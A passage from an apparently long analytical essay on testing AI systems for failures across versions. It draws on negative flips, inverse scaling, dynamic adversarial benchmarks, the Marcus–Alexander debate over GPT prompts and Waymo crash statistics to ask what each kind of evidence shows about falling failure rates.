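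The forecasts also assume that future requests come from the same source as the sample, but users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers adapt to the answers they get. The largest tests were only about a thousand times the size of the sample, whereas popular models answer billions of requests. Someone has to define the unwanted behaviour first, so the method can forecast how often a known kind of failure will occur but not how many unknown kinds remain.

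## When the yield should fall from one system to the next, and when it need not

The yield formula assumes that developers repair each failure and change nothing else. AI companies usually replace the whole system instead, and the replacement can have failures of its own. A tester can count on finding no more failure classes in the new system than in the old one only under three conditions:

1. The tasks for both systems come from the same population.
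2. The same tester runs the same number of tests on each system, without using its answers to choose the next task.
3. The new system succeeds at every task at which the old one succeeded.

Suppose a tester gives both systems the same 1,000 tasks. The new system then fails only tasks that the old system also failed. As long as those failures still have the same causes, the new system can't show a class of failure that the old one didn't. If the tester instead draws a separate random sample for each system from the same population, this holds on average.

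The second condition rules out searches that follow up on failures. Improving the system can redirect such a search to an area where it finds more failures, as happened when researchers blocked the passing trick used against KataGo.

The tester also has to count new classes of failure from the first test. Suppose a class that appeared in one test out of 100 in the old system appears in one out of 10,000 in the new one. The first 1,000 tests will almost certainly reveal it in the old system, but have only about a 10% chance of revealing it in the new one. The next 9,000 tests have a 54% chance of revealing it for the first time in the new system, and almost no chance in the old one, because it will almost certainly have been found already. A tester who looked only at these later tests could think the new system was worse.

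The yield may stay the same even when all three conditions hold, because an exact copy of the old system would also meet them. A tester can check the third condition by running the old system on the new one's failures. If the old system reliably gets any of them right, the condition does not hold.

### Right answers that an update loses

Ordinary training reduces the average error but does nothing to protect the particular answers that the old model got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flip" for an answer that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting values. Both had 78.3% accuracy, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the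 other would fix 5.2% of the answers and break another 5.2%. Each of those figures would be about 17% if the copies' mistakes were unrelated, so the copies shared most of their mistakes. Even updating from AlexNet, a much weaker classifier, to ResNet-152 turned 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

A new version of a language model can also get a question wrong that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from the small open models Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, which had to calculate a teacher's weekly income. Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The old model correctly answered $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes instead of 33, as if Judy taught only five classes from Monday to Friday.

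Sheng and Lu found that, on multiple-choice questions, an update mostly lost answers that the old model had given with low confidence. On one of their two programming tests, however, the old model's confidence predicted the losses barely better than chance.

Some apparent losses are noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%, but Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, with the losses concentrated in physics. Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 on 12.7%, but chance could have produced that many losses. When Cacioli compared single answers from the Llama models instead, a quarter of the apparent changes were noise, and 42% of the reliable changes didn't show up. A tester should therefore ask both systems a question repeatedly before reporting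 that an update made the answers worse.

These are small models, but newer commercial ones show the same pattern. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive models to grade how well a passage answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Some updates lowered overall agreement. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, agreement on one set of passages fell from 56% to 36% with one prompt, but rose from 39% to 45% with another. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the new errors may be reasonable disagreements. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), agreement with human essay scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6.

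Developers can reduce these losses if they try to. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the old model's output, with extra weight on images that the old model had got right. They also tried averaging the output of many models. They tested both methods on a smaller classifier:

| Training of the new model | Its error rate | Images that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% |
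| With the penalty | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Average of many models | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging used about 16 times as many parameters, which would take a lot of computing power for a large language model. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes a related method for language models. The method cut negative flips by 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1% to 5% where the new model was far better than the old one. So the third condition is hardest to meet when the new model improves most on the old one.

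A company can come closer to meeting it by changing less. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) keeps the old model's answers and adds only the option to decline, with a threshold set to limit how many correct answers are blocked. This makes a system safer without teaching it to solve anything new.

### Errors that grow with size or longer reasoning

Negative flips can be an accident of retraining, but some errors have become steadily more common as models improved at predicting text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. In one winning task, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and then asks a question that depends on the new value. Larger models were more likely to ignore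 the new definition. The tasks were fair, because people agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt, or imitate bad reasoning in their training data more faithfully. They may also do an easier task that resembles the one they were given, or pick up a misleading pattern from a few correct examples in the prompt.

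Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. They suspect, but didn't test, that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models learn to ignore it. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on the four tasks where performance had only got worse.

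The recovery was often incomplete, with the largest model doing no better than the smallest. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as it did on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input. A tester therefore can't safely assume that a trend in either direction will continue with the next model.

Those models are long out of date, but *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) lists 115 problems on which bigger models still do worse, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each test it examined. Selecting problems because the larger models did badly on them exaggerates the effect, so the larger models would probably not do worse on some of the 115 in a new run.

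Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant calculations to simple questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The older contest tasks showed little of this effect, so the causes are probably different.

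On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. Accuracy didn't fall like this when the researchers told the model to reason for longer, so confusion may have caused the long answers rather than resulted from them.

Training can sometimes fix the problem, as *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports for a model that answers questions about sound. The models that Gema and colleagues tested are more than a year old, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still warns that extra reasoning can amplify mistakes unless something reliable checks the results. When a new system reasons for longer by default, a tester should also run it at a lower reasoning setting to see whether any new failures come from the model or from the extra reasoning.

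### Better testers and new kinds of task

Testers can also improve while the system stays the same. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built a small game and a program with a deliberate mistake in how it worked out hidden information. The mistake made the program lose every game. None of the 8,156 checks from two thousand random games exposed it. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game played by a competent program, four checks failed, so the yield rose from zero mistakes to one with practically the same effort.

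To tell whether a higher yield comes from a better tester or a worse system, the tester has to run the new method on the old system too. Companies often withdraw old models, which makes this impossible. Keeping a copy of an open model and testing it every year would help, because the copy doesn't change, so any rise in its yield must come from the tester.

New abilities can raise the yield even while the failure rate falls. Suppose the old system fails all 1,000 picture puzzles because it can't read images. The new system can read images and fails only 40, but for 15 different reasons. The failure rate has fallen from 100% to 4%, and the tester has found 15 classes of failure instead of one. All three conditions hold here, but the causes of the remaining failures have changed.

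People also give a better system work they wouldn't have given the old one. A model that can run a project for a day can fail in ways that never come up in a single reply. These tasks are a new population, so testers need to count failures on them separately.

### Three trends from the same two systems

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 variants of a puzzle on two systems. The old system fails 100 and the new one fails 50, including 20 that the old one also failed. The new system has therefore fixed 80 failures and introduced 30.

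| Variants in the test | Old system's failures | New system's failures |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| The 100 that the old system failed | 100% | 20% |
| The 50 that the new system failed | 40% | 100% |

A fresh random sample of variants would show the failure rate falling from about 10% to about 5%. Someone who reruns only the old system's failures sees a drop from 100% to 20% and may think the problem is nearly solved. Someone who tests each system only on variants it is known to fail gets 100% for both, so nothing seems to have improved.

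Only the fresh sample estimates the failure rate. Rerunning the old failures can't reveal any of the 30 new failures, and a set made up only of current failures always gives a failure rate of 100%.

If every later update did the same, fixing 80% of the failures and breaking one in 30 of the successes, the failure rate would go from 10% to 5%, then 4.2%, and then level off at 4%. Each new system would then fail 40 of the 1,000 variants. Eight of those failures would be left over from the previous system, and 32 would be on variants the previous system got right. A tester could keep finding failures at the same rate forever, even though the developers fixed most of them every time. For the rate to approach zero, later updates must also break a smaller share of the successes.

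### What happens when developers train on the failures

*Dynabench* (2021) presents a platform where people write questions that fool the newest model. Developers can then train on those questions, and people look for new ones. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how far repeating this can go.

In their model, people find all the failures of the latest system. The next system trains on an equal mixture of ordinary tasks and the failures of each earlier system. Training isn't perfect, so every system may still fail a share ε of its own mixture. At the end, all the systems vote on each answer.

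With ε at 1%, three rounds go like this:

1. System A trains on ordinary tasks and fails at most 1% of them.
2. System B trains on a mixture that is half ordinary tasks and half A's failures. It may fail 1% of the mixture, so it fails at most 2% of either half. A and B therefore both fail on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of ordinary tasks.
3. System C trains on ordinary tasks, A's failures and B's failures in equal parts, and fails at most 3% of each. It shares at most 0.03% of ordinary tasks with A's failures and, because B may fail 2% of ordinary tasks, at most 0.06% with B's.

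The vote is wrong only when at least two systems are wrong, which happens on at most 0.11% of ordinary tasks. The general limit is 11ε², so three rounds can make a small error much smaller.

After that, progress can stop. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which the vote still has an error of at least ε²/8. This can happen because each earlier set of failures makes up a smaller share of the mixture as rounds are added. In round 50, each set is only 2% of the mixture, so a system that is allowed to fail on 1% of the mixture can fail again on half of one set.

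This is a worst case and doesn't have to happen. To see how often it might, the process was simulated 100 times with small photographs and 50 times with pairs of sentences. An earlier model had classified every example correctly, so an error of zero was possible. On average, the error fell at first and then levelled off above zero. Repeating the three-round process three times and combining the results by vote lowers the limit to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds.

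Wrong or ambiguous answers make things worse. If more than a fraction ε of the tasks have random answers, no system can learn them, so they keep showing up as failures and take up a large part of the mixture. This leaves less training on the tasks that do have a right answer.

The theory assumes that ε stays the same, but a company can lower ε by training a larger model on more data, so the result doesn't mean that AI systems in general will stall after three rounds. The theory also assumes that people find every failure, so it can't predict the yield. Forgetting doesn't explain what happened in Go either. After nine rounds of defence, KataGo still handled the old attacks well but lost to a new one.

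### Errors that are rare but close to everything

Failures can be easy to reach even when the failure rate is very low. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. A network receives the coordinates of a point in 500 dimensions. The point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which.

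After training, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But when the researchers searched for errors starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found them at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation lies in the geometry of many dimensions. On an ordinary globe, a cap around the North Pole with 1% of the surface is far from most places. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, wherever one draws it, and a cap with 1% of the surface reaches nearly down to it. A random point is therefore close to the cap. Scattering the errors over the sphere would only bring them closer. If μ is the error rate and *n* the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

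Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share μ of its area left. With *n* = 500, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only a little more than doubles the distance.

This limit does not apply to a system with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues used 50 million points to train a simpler network whose design suited the task, and it learned an exact solution. When they trained it on a million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, and they estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. But 325 of the 500 numbers that defined its boundary were outside the correct range, and a search could find errors. With fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors even in the original network, although it could have missed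 some.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument beyond these two spheres, but it is still uncertain how much of the argument applies to real images. For pictures of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the pictures and lay about five times as far from a typical picture as a real network's errors did. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force errors to be close to typical pictures of digits. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere result as a warning, not a proof that reliable image recognition is impossible.

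The result carries over only weakly to games and puzzles, because they change in whole steps. Strings of yes-or-no choices follow a similar rule, but with 100 choices, failures that make up 1% of all strings can still be about 12 changes away from a typical string. Most puzzles have far fewer than 100 parts. A small step in a game or puzzle can also change the right answer, which moving a point around its sphere never does. For example, removing one counter in Nim can turn a winning position into a losing one, so a failure next to a success is less surprising.

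More importantly, a tester can often check a small game completely. Nim with five heaps of 0 to 7 counters has only 32,768 positions, and a tester can use a solver to check a program's move in each one. If every move is correct, the program has no failures in that game. This doesn't cover other rules or other ways of describing the game, and no one can list all of those. The sphere result is more relevant when a model is given a picture of the board, since a picture consists of thousands of numbers.

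### Methods that remove many failures at once

Testers are most likely to run out of failures to find where a system stops relying on resemblance to its examples and uses a general method. Someone who learns to search through the possible arrangements in the river-crossing puzzle doesn't need to learn each variant separately. A proof checker rejects every proof with an invalid step, whatever mistake led to it. If one method replaces many unreliable habits, the yield can drop suddenly rather than gradually.

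Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model the written rules and five sample games and asked it to write a program that simulates the game, rather than asking it for moves. They checked the program against the sample games and had the model correct any errors. A standard search then used the program to look ahead, running 1,000 simulations per move. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search needs no further training, as long as the program's rules are correct.

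Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, four of which they had invented. In the five games without hidden information, the model wrote correct programs, and the search played about as well with them as with the true rules. In all five, the search also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its own moves. Across all ten games, including those with hidden information, it beat or matched Gemini in nine.

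Gin rummy was the main exception to the model's success in writing programs. Its scoring has many stages, and after 500 calls to the model, the program still mispredicted at least a fifth of the test transitions from one position to the next. The program beat Gemini anyway, but only because Gemini played very badly.

A program can also pass its checks and still be wrong. Aguilar Martín left one rule out of a game's description. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A check of five random games would miss the omission 88% of the time, and a check of 100 would miss it 8% of the time.

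A program without the rule matched the real game in at least 98% of the positions the search visited, but its win rate was about 40%, compared with 50% for a program that had the rule. Extra sample games didn't help. The models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, were good at turning written rules into code but didn't work out the missing rule from examples.

Such a system can still misread a rule, overlook one that rarely applies, or answer from memory when it should have written a program. A tester who only makes the board bigger will mostly test the search. Testers are more likely to find new failures by changing how the rules are written, or by adding a rule that almost never applies in random play but always comes up in good play.

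## What happened when tests were repeated on later systems

A tester can ask a new system the questions that an old system got wrong, or look for new questions that the new system gets wrong. Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander began arguing in 2022 about what such failures mean. They often failed to address each other's arguments, because Alexander mostly retested old failures while Marcus mostly pointed to new ones.

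### The prompts that early GPT models failed

In January 2020, Marcus gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, unfinished sentences to complete. One described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Later that year, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger, and Marcus wrote a new set of prompts with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

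*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, most of them pairs that used the same prompt at two settings. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In one failure, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

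The 45% failure rate doesn't apply to any wider population of questions, and Marcus and Davis call their own totals "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly. They didn't record how many they dropped, so the yield can't be calculated.

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander (2022) gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. It got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the marking is, and he scored it 4.5 out of six on the others. For each prompt he also tried a similar one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's prompts to the training data.

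Alexander argued from past experience. Critics would list things a model couldn't do, a larger model of the same kind would do most of them a year or two later, and the critics would find slightly harder things. He expected the same to happen with the next list. He said this pattern didn't prove Marcus wrong, since developers could correct a crude chatbot's mistakes one at a time without making it intelligent.

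Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the chance of a right answer to any given prompt had probably gone up. But he was interested in kinds of problem, such as physical and social reasoning, and thought none had gone away. In his view, newer systems had more text to imitate but still had no model of how the world works, so they remained easy to break. Davis had just broken GPT-3 on his first try by asking when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. It answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born.

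Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same result. Both men thought GPT-4 would still fail, but less often. Marcus allowed that it might give fewer absurd answers per attempt.

Alexander and Marcus mainly disagreed about what it would take to remove the failures, which counting failed prompts could not settle. Alexander gave a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without another paradigm shift. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus gave a 90% chance that a shift was needed and an 80% chance that it would have to include symbol manipulation, as in traditional programs.

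### A rerun of the whole set

Davis noticed a flaw in Alexander's method. If a tester tries only the prompts that the old version got wrong, the new version can't do worse. He and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, and reported the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022):

| GPT-3 version | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
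| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Some answers got worse. In one prompt, six frogs are on a log, then two leave and three join. The 2020 version correctly gave the new total as seven, but the 2022 version gave five. Davis and Marcus ran each prompt only once in 2022, at a setting that made the answers partly random, so the wrong answer could be due to chance.

Luck could also explain much of Alexander's result. If GPT-3 had a 50% chance of getting each prompt right and never improved, it would still get three right on average when retried on six prompts it had failed once. The rise from 45% to 50% in the full rerun is also weak evidence of improvement, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

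The failures had clearly become less bizarre, which the totals don't show because they count every failure equally. In 2020, a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ended with someone founding the Cremation Association of North America. In a 2022 failure, a meeting starts at 3:30 and the narrator has to catch a train at 4:30. GPT-3 wrote that the meeting lasted over an hour and that the narrator barely reached the station in time. This is wrong, but a careless person could have written it.

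Nobody had measured how well people do on these prompts. Alexander tried them on a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. This suggests that the questions were harder, or less clear, than they looked, though one child isn't much of a human baseline. Alexander also disputed some of the marking. Marcus had marked GPT-2 wrong for continuing "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander replied that an American who mentions being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English.

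### The same prompts on later models

In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's essay. By then the prompts had been on the web for years, and readers suspected that GPT-4 had seen them in training. One reader reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the published discussions mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying them wouldn't have helped.

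The same discussion also included new failures, in which GPT-4 made mistakes when asked for a particular word or letter in a sentence. Several readers blamed the way language models receive text, in chunks that are often longer than a letter. That wouldn't as easily explain mistakes about whole words.

The post invited Marcus to write prompts that would defeat GPT-4, most of which would also defeat GPT-5. This is a better test than either man had tried, because the critic must say in advance which failures will last. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus complained instead that nobody could predict which problems GPT-4 would fail on without knowing what was in its training data. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but it also makes it harder to claim that later systems will keep failing on a particular kind of problem.

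Marcus found more errors in early 2025. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, for a table of the US states with their populations and incomes, and it left out some of the states. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd (2025) gave the same questions to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already released, and o1 made none of the mistakes. Marcus's test showed that a widely used product still failed, but not that the best available model did.

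By September 2026, Marcus was making predictions about a different kind of work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the new model impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He also felt vindicated by reports that the model wrote itself symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games as it played them. Alexander could reply that a language model had learned to do this without anyone adding a separate symbolic system, so both sides may keep arguing about paradigms even if they agree about what the model can do.

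Open-ended work is a new set of tasks, so failures on it can't be compared with GPT-3's mistakes about fruit juice. An old kind of failure may also have returned. In his November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wants, a weakness he had thought was in the past. He is reporting an impression and doesn't count the failures.

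The test by Kelly and colleagues is the best current evidence on short, easy questions. When one correct try was enough, the top five models passed every family of questions. When every try had to be right, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This means it got at least one try wrong in roughly ten of the 136 families. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Most of the remaining errors involve pictures, whereas Marcus's early prompts were all text.

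### A bet about pictures

The bet in Alexander's title was about programs that make pictures from descriptions. He had found that one of them, OpenAI's DALL-E, mixed up the parts of a scene, and he expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought the problem was much deeper and offered to bet on it.

*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* describes a bet that, by June 2025, a program would get at least three of five pictures right, with ten tries at each. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder.

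Alexander announced after three months that he had won. Readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right, and a team of professional data labellers agreed, so he withdrew the claim. About two and a half years into the bet, Google's Imagen 3 got four of the five pictures right and failed only the raven. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the official judge ruled in Alexander's favour in 2025. He was right that the errors would go away without a new approach to AI, but he expected this to happen much sooner than it did.

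Because the bet allowed ten tries, it tested whether a program could draw the scene at all, not whether it could do so reliably. A program that gets a picture right one time in five has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries.

Davis's own picture tests are better for comparing systems, because he repeated the same prompts with the same amount of help. He gave ChatGPT three chances at each of 17 pictures and described what was wrong after each failure. Most of the pictures had unusual parts, such as a rabbit with human ears. ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 in November 2024 and on only four in July 2025 (Davis, 2025, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*). The prompts were old, dating from 2022, but the retest included pictures that ChatGPT had got right before as well as those it had got wrong.

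In July he also tried one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT failed all three times. He had written the prompt after seeing the program fail to draw the second pedal in another picture, so finding a new failure on the first try is less surprising than it sounds. The two bicycle failures should probably count as one class. A third picture went wrong because of the bicycle's chain.

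### How hard it became to find new failures

If failures are running out, testers should have to work harder to find each new one. Hardly anyone in this dispute recorded how much work it took, but Davis's remarks over the years give some idea. He has good reason to keep looking, since he describes himself as "a notorious AI-skeptic".

In 2022, Davis got GPT-3 to fail on his first try with the dead cow question. In June 2025, he wrote or collected 20 slightly unusual mathematics problems that he thought a good college student could solve. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (2025), he reports that the best of three OpenAI systems, o4-mini-high with web search, scored 16⅔ out of 20. One problem took Davis three hours to solve, and all three systems found a simpler proof than his. He concluded that it would now be "laborious" to collect many problems of this sort that the best system got wrong.

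The problems the system got wrong weren't especially hard. In one, it had to find all the numbers *x* for which *x*, multiplied by itself rounded up, lies between 32 and 50. It gave the positive solutions but left out the negative ones, though the question included a negative number as an example. Davis says most of the mistakes were ones a person might make.

This is only suggestive evidence that the yield is falling, because it comes from mathematics, which reasoning models are particularly good at, rather than from everyday physics and biology. Davis also tried the picture prompts that summer and immediately found a new failure. Finding failures may have become laborious in some areas while remaining easy in others. The model is now well over a year old, so his estimate of the effort is probably too low for current systems.

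Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists 14 reports from 2016 to July 2025, on subjects from translation to rhyme. Only a few repeat an earlier test. Together, the 14 reports show that a determined tester kept finding failures in new systems for nine years, but their subjects vary too much to show whether failures became harder to find.

Google now offers $50,000 in prizes in a public contest for questions that models still get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). In 2020, two critics and a volunteer with access to GPT-3 were enough to find such questions. The prizes don't prove that failures have become rare, because a company might also pay to collect a large variety of common ones.

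### Questions written in rounds

Researchers have also searched for failures in a way that let them count the attempts. In *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues paid people to write statements that would fool a language system. The system had to determine whether a short passage implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. When the system answered incorrectly, other people checked that the writer's answer was correct. The researchers then trained a stronger system, partly on these questions, and started another round.

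About 18% of writers' attempts to fool the system produced a confirmed failure in the first round, compared with about 8% in the second and 9% in the third. The third round also used passages from new sources, which may have made the system easier to fool and kept the rate from falling further. These figures count failed questions, not failure classes, so they are only a rough measure of yield.

Later systems still had trouble with the old questions. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ordinary questions of the same type, then tested them on all three rounds, where guessing would score about 33%.

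| Round | Attempts that fooled the system at the time | Best later score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 8% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 49.6% |

The best model scored about 92% on ordinary questions. The later rounds were harder for these models too, even though the question writers had been trying to fool different systems. A question that fools a strong system is probably difficult for reasons beyond that system's own quirks.

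Other old test sets were no longer difficult. On one of them, *Breaking NLI*, models of many sizes did well, and the best score was 97.9%. Larger models usually did better on simple checks of basic skills, but on several of these checks accuracy dropped by 10 points from one model size to the next. Gupta and colleagues' models were small even for their time, so their scores are very weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

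Dynabench extended this procedure to other tasks. Three rounds are too few to show a long-term trend, so Eric Wallace and colleagues ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022). They used a small set of passages, which made that many rounds feasible. On a separate test by experts, models trained on the questions written to fool them made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary questions.

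Because the experts' questions were new, the training did more than correct individual answers. But the result compares two kinds of training and doesn't show whether new failures were becoming rarer. The set of passages was also small, so the improvement may not extend to other subjects. Shirali and colleagues proved that, in theory, progress from such rounds can stall after the first few.

### Trick questions with a human baseline

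SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with irrelevant details that can lead a model to do a needless calculation. In one, someone drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the model must say how many whole cubes are left at the end. The question includes numbers that could be used for algebra, but the answer is zero because the ice has melted. Nine people who took the test averaged 83.7%.

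| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 version | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |

The best score rose 14 points in the last five months of this period, leaving it about seven points below the human average. Those results are a year old, and current models have probably closed the gap. Most of the questions are private, so models can't simply have memorised published answers.

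A fixed set like this measures the failure rate on its own questions fairly well, but it can't show whether an equally determined author could write 200 new questions that today's models would get wrong. The human score shows that some of the questions trick people too.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars encounter unusual situations whether or not anyone looks for them, and companies in the United States have to report the cars' crashes. This makes the cars a useful check on puzzle results, since a tester can always find a puzzle odd enough to make a system fail.

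Phil Koopman, whom Marcus quoted on the overturned trailer, described the general problem in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). A company can test a self-driving car on the road and fix the cause of each failure, but progress is slow if most surprises come from an enormous number of rare situations, as the yield formula shows for a long tail. Koopman concluded that a car also needs to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe without understanding it.

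A car can fail to identify an object and still stop safely in front of it. The crash rate can therefore fall even if the number of situations the car can't interpret does not.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published comparisons with human drivers in the same areas. It reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, and 91% fewer over 127 million miles up to September 2025. Crashes this severe are so rare that both percentages depend on a few cases, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the large gap between Waymo and human drivers.

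The cars still made mistakes in unusual situations. In May 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles to correct software that had led to collisions with gates and chains across the road. In December it issued another recall because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Stopped school buses are common, so rarity alone doesn't explain this failure. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such incidents, including some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them.

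Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off hundreds of traffic lights. Waymo explained that its cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had passed thousands of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow and cars blocked the streets. Testing one car at one junction would not have revealed this failure, because a single dark light was a familiar problem.

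The size of the fleet also affects how many failures people hear about. Suppose a person drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime. Waymo's cars drove 127 million miles, about as far as 210 such people, so they would encounter a once-in-a-lifetime situation about 210 times. As the fleet grows, reports of strange failures can become more frequent even if the cars become safer per mile.

### Which question each case answers

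| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Alexander's retests, GPT-4 on the same prompts, the picture bet | None of the three, because they only show whether old failures remain |
| Davis and Marcus's full rerun, Davis's 17 pictures, SimpleBench | How often a system fails, on one fixed set |
| The dead cow, GPT-4's trouble with words and letters, the bicycle pedals | Whether any failure exists |
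| *Adversarial NLI* | How many failures a given effort finds, though not how many classes |
| Davis's mathematics problems | How often a system fails on new problems, with a hint that finding failures takes more effort |
| Waymo's crash rates | How often a system fails badly in ordinary use |
| Waymo's recalls and the power cut | Whether any failure exists |

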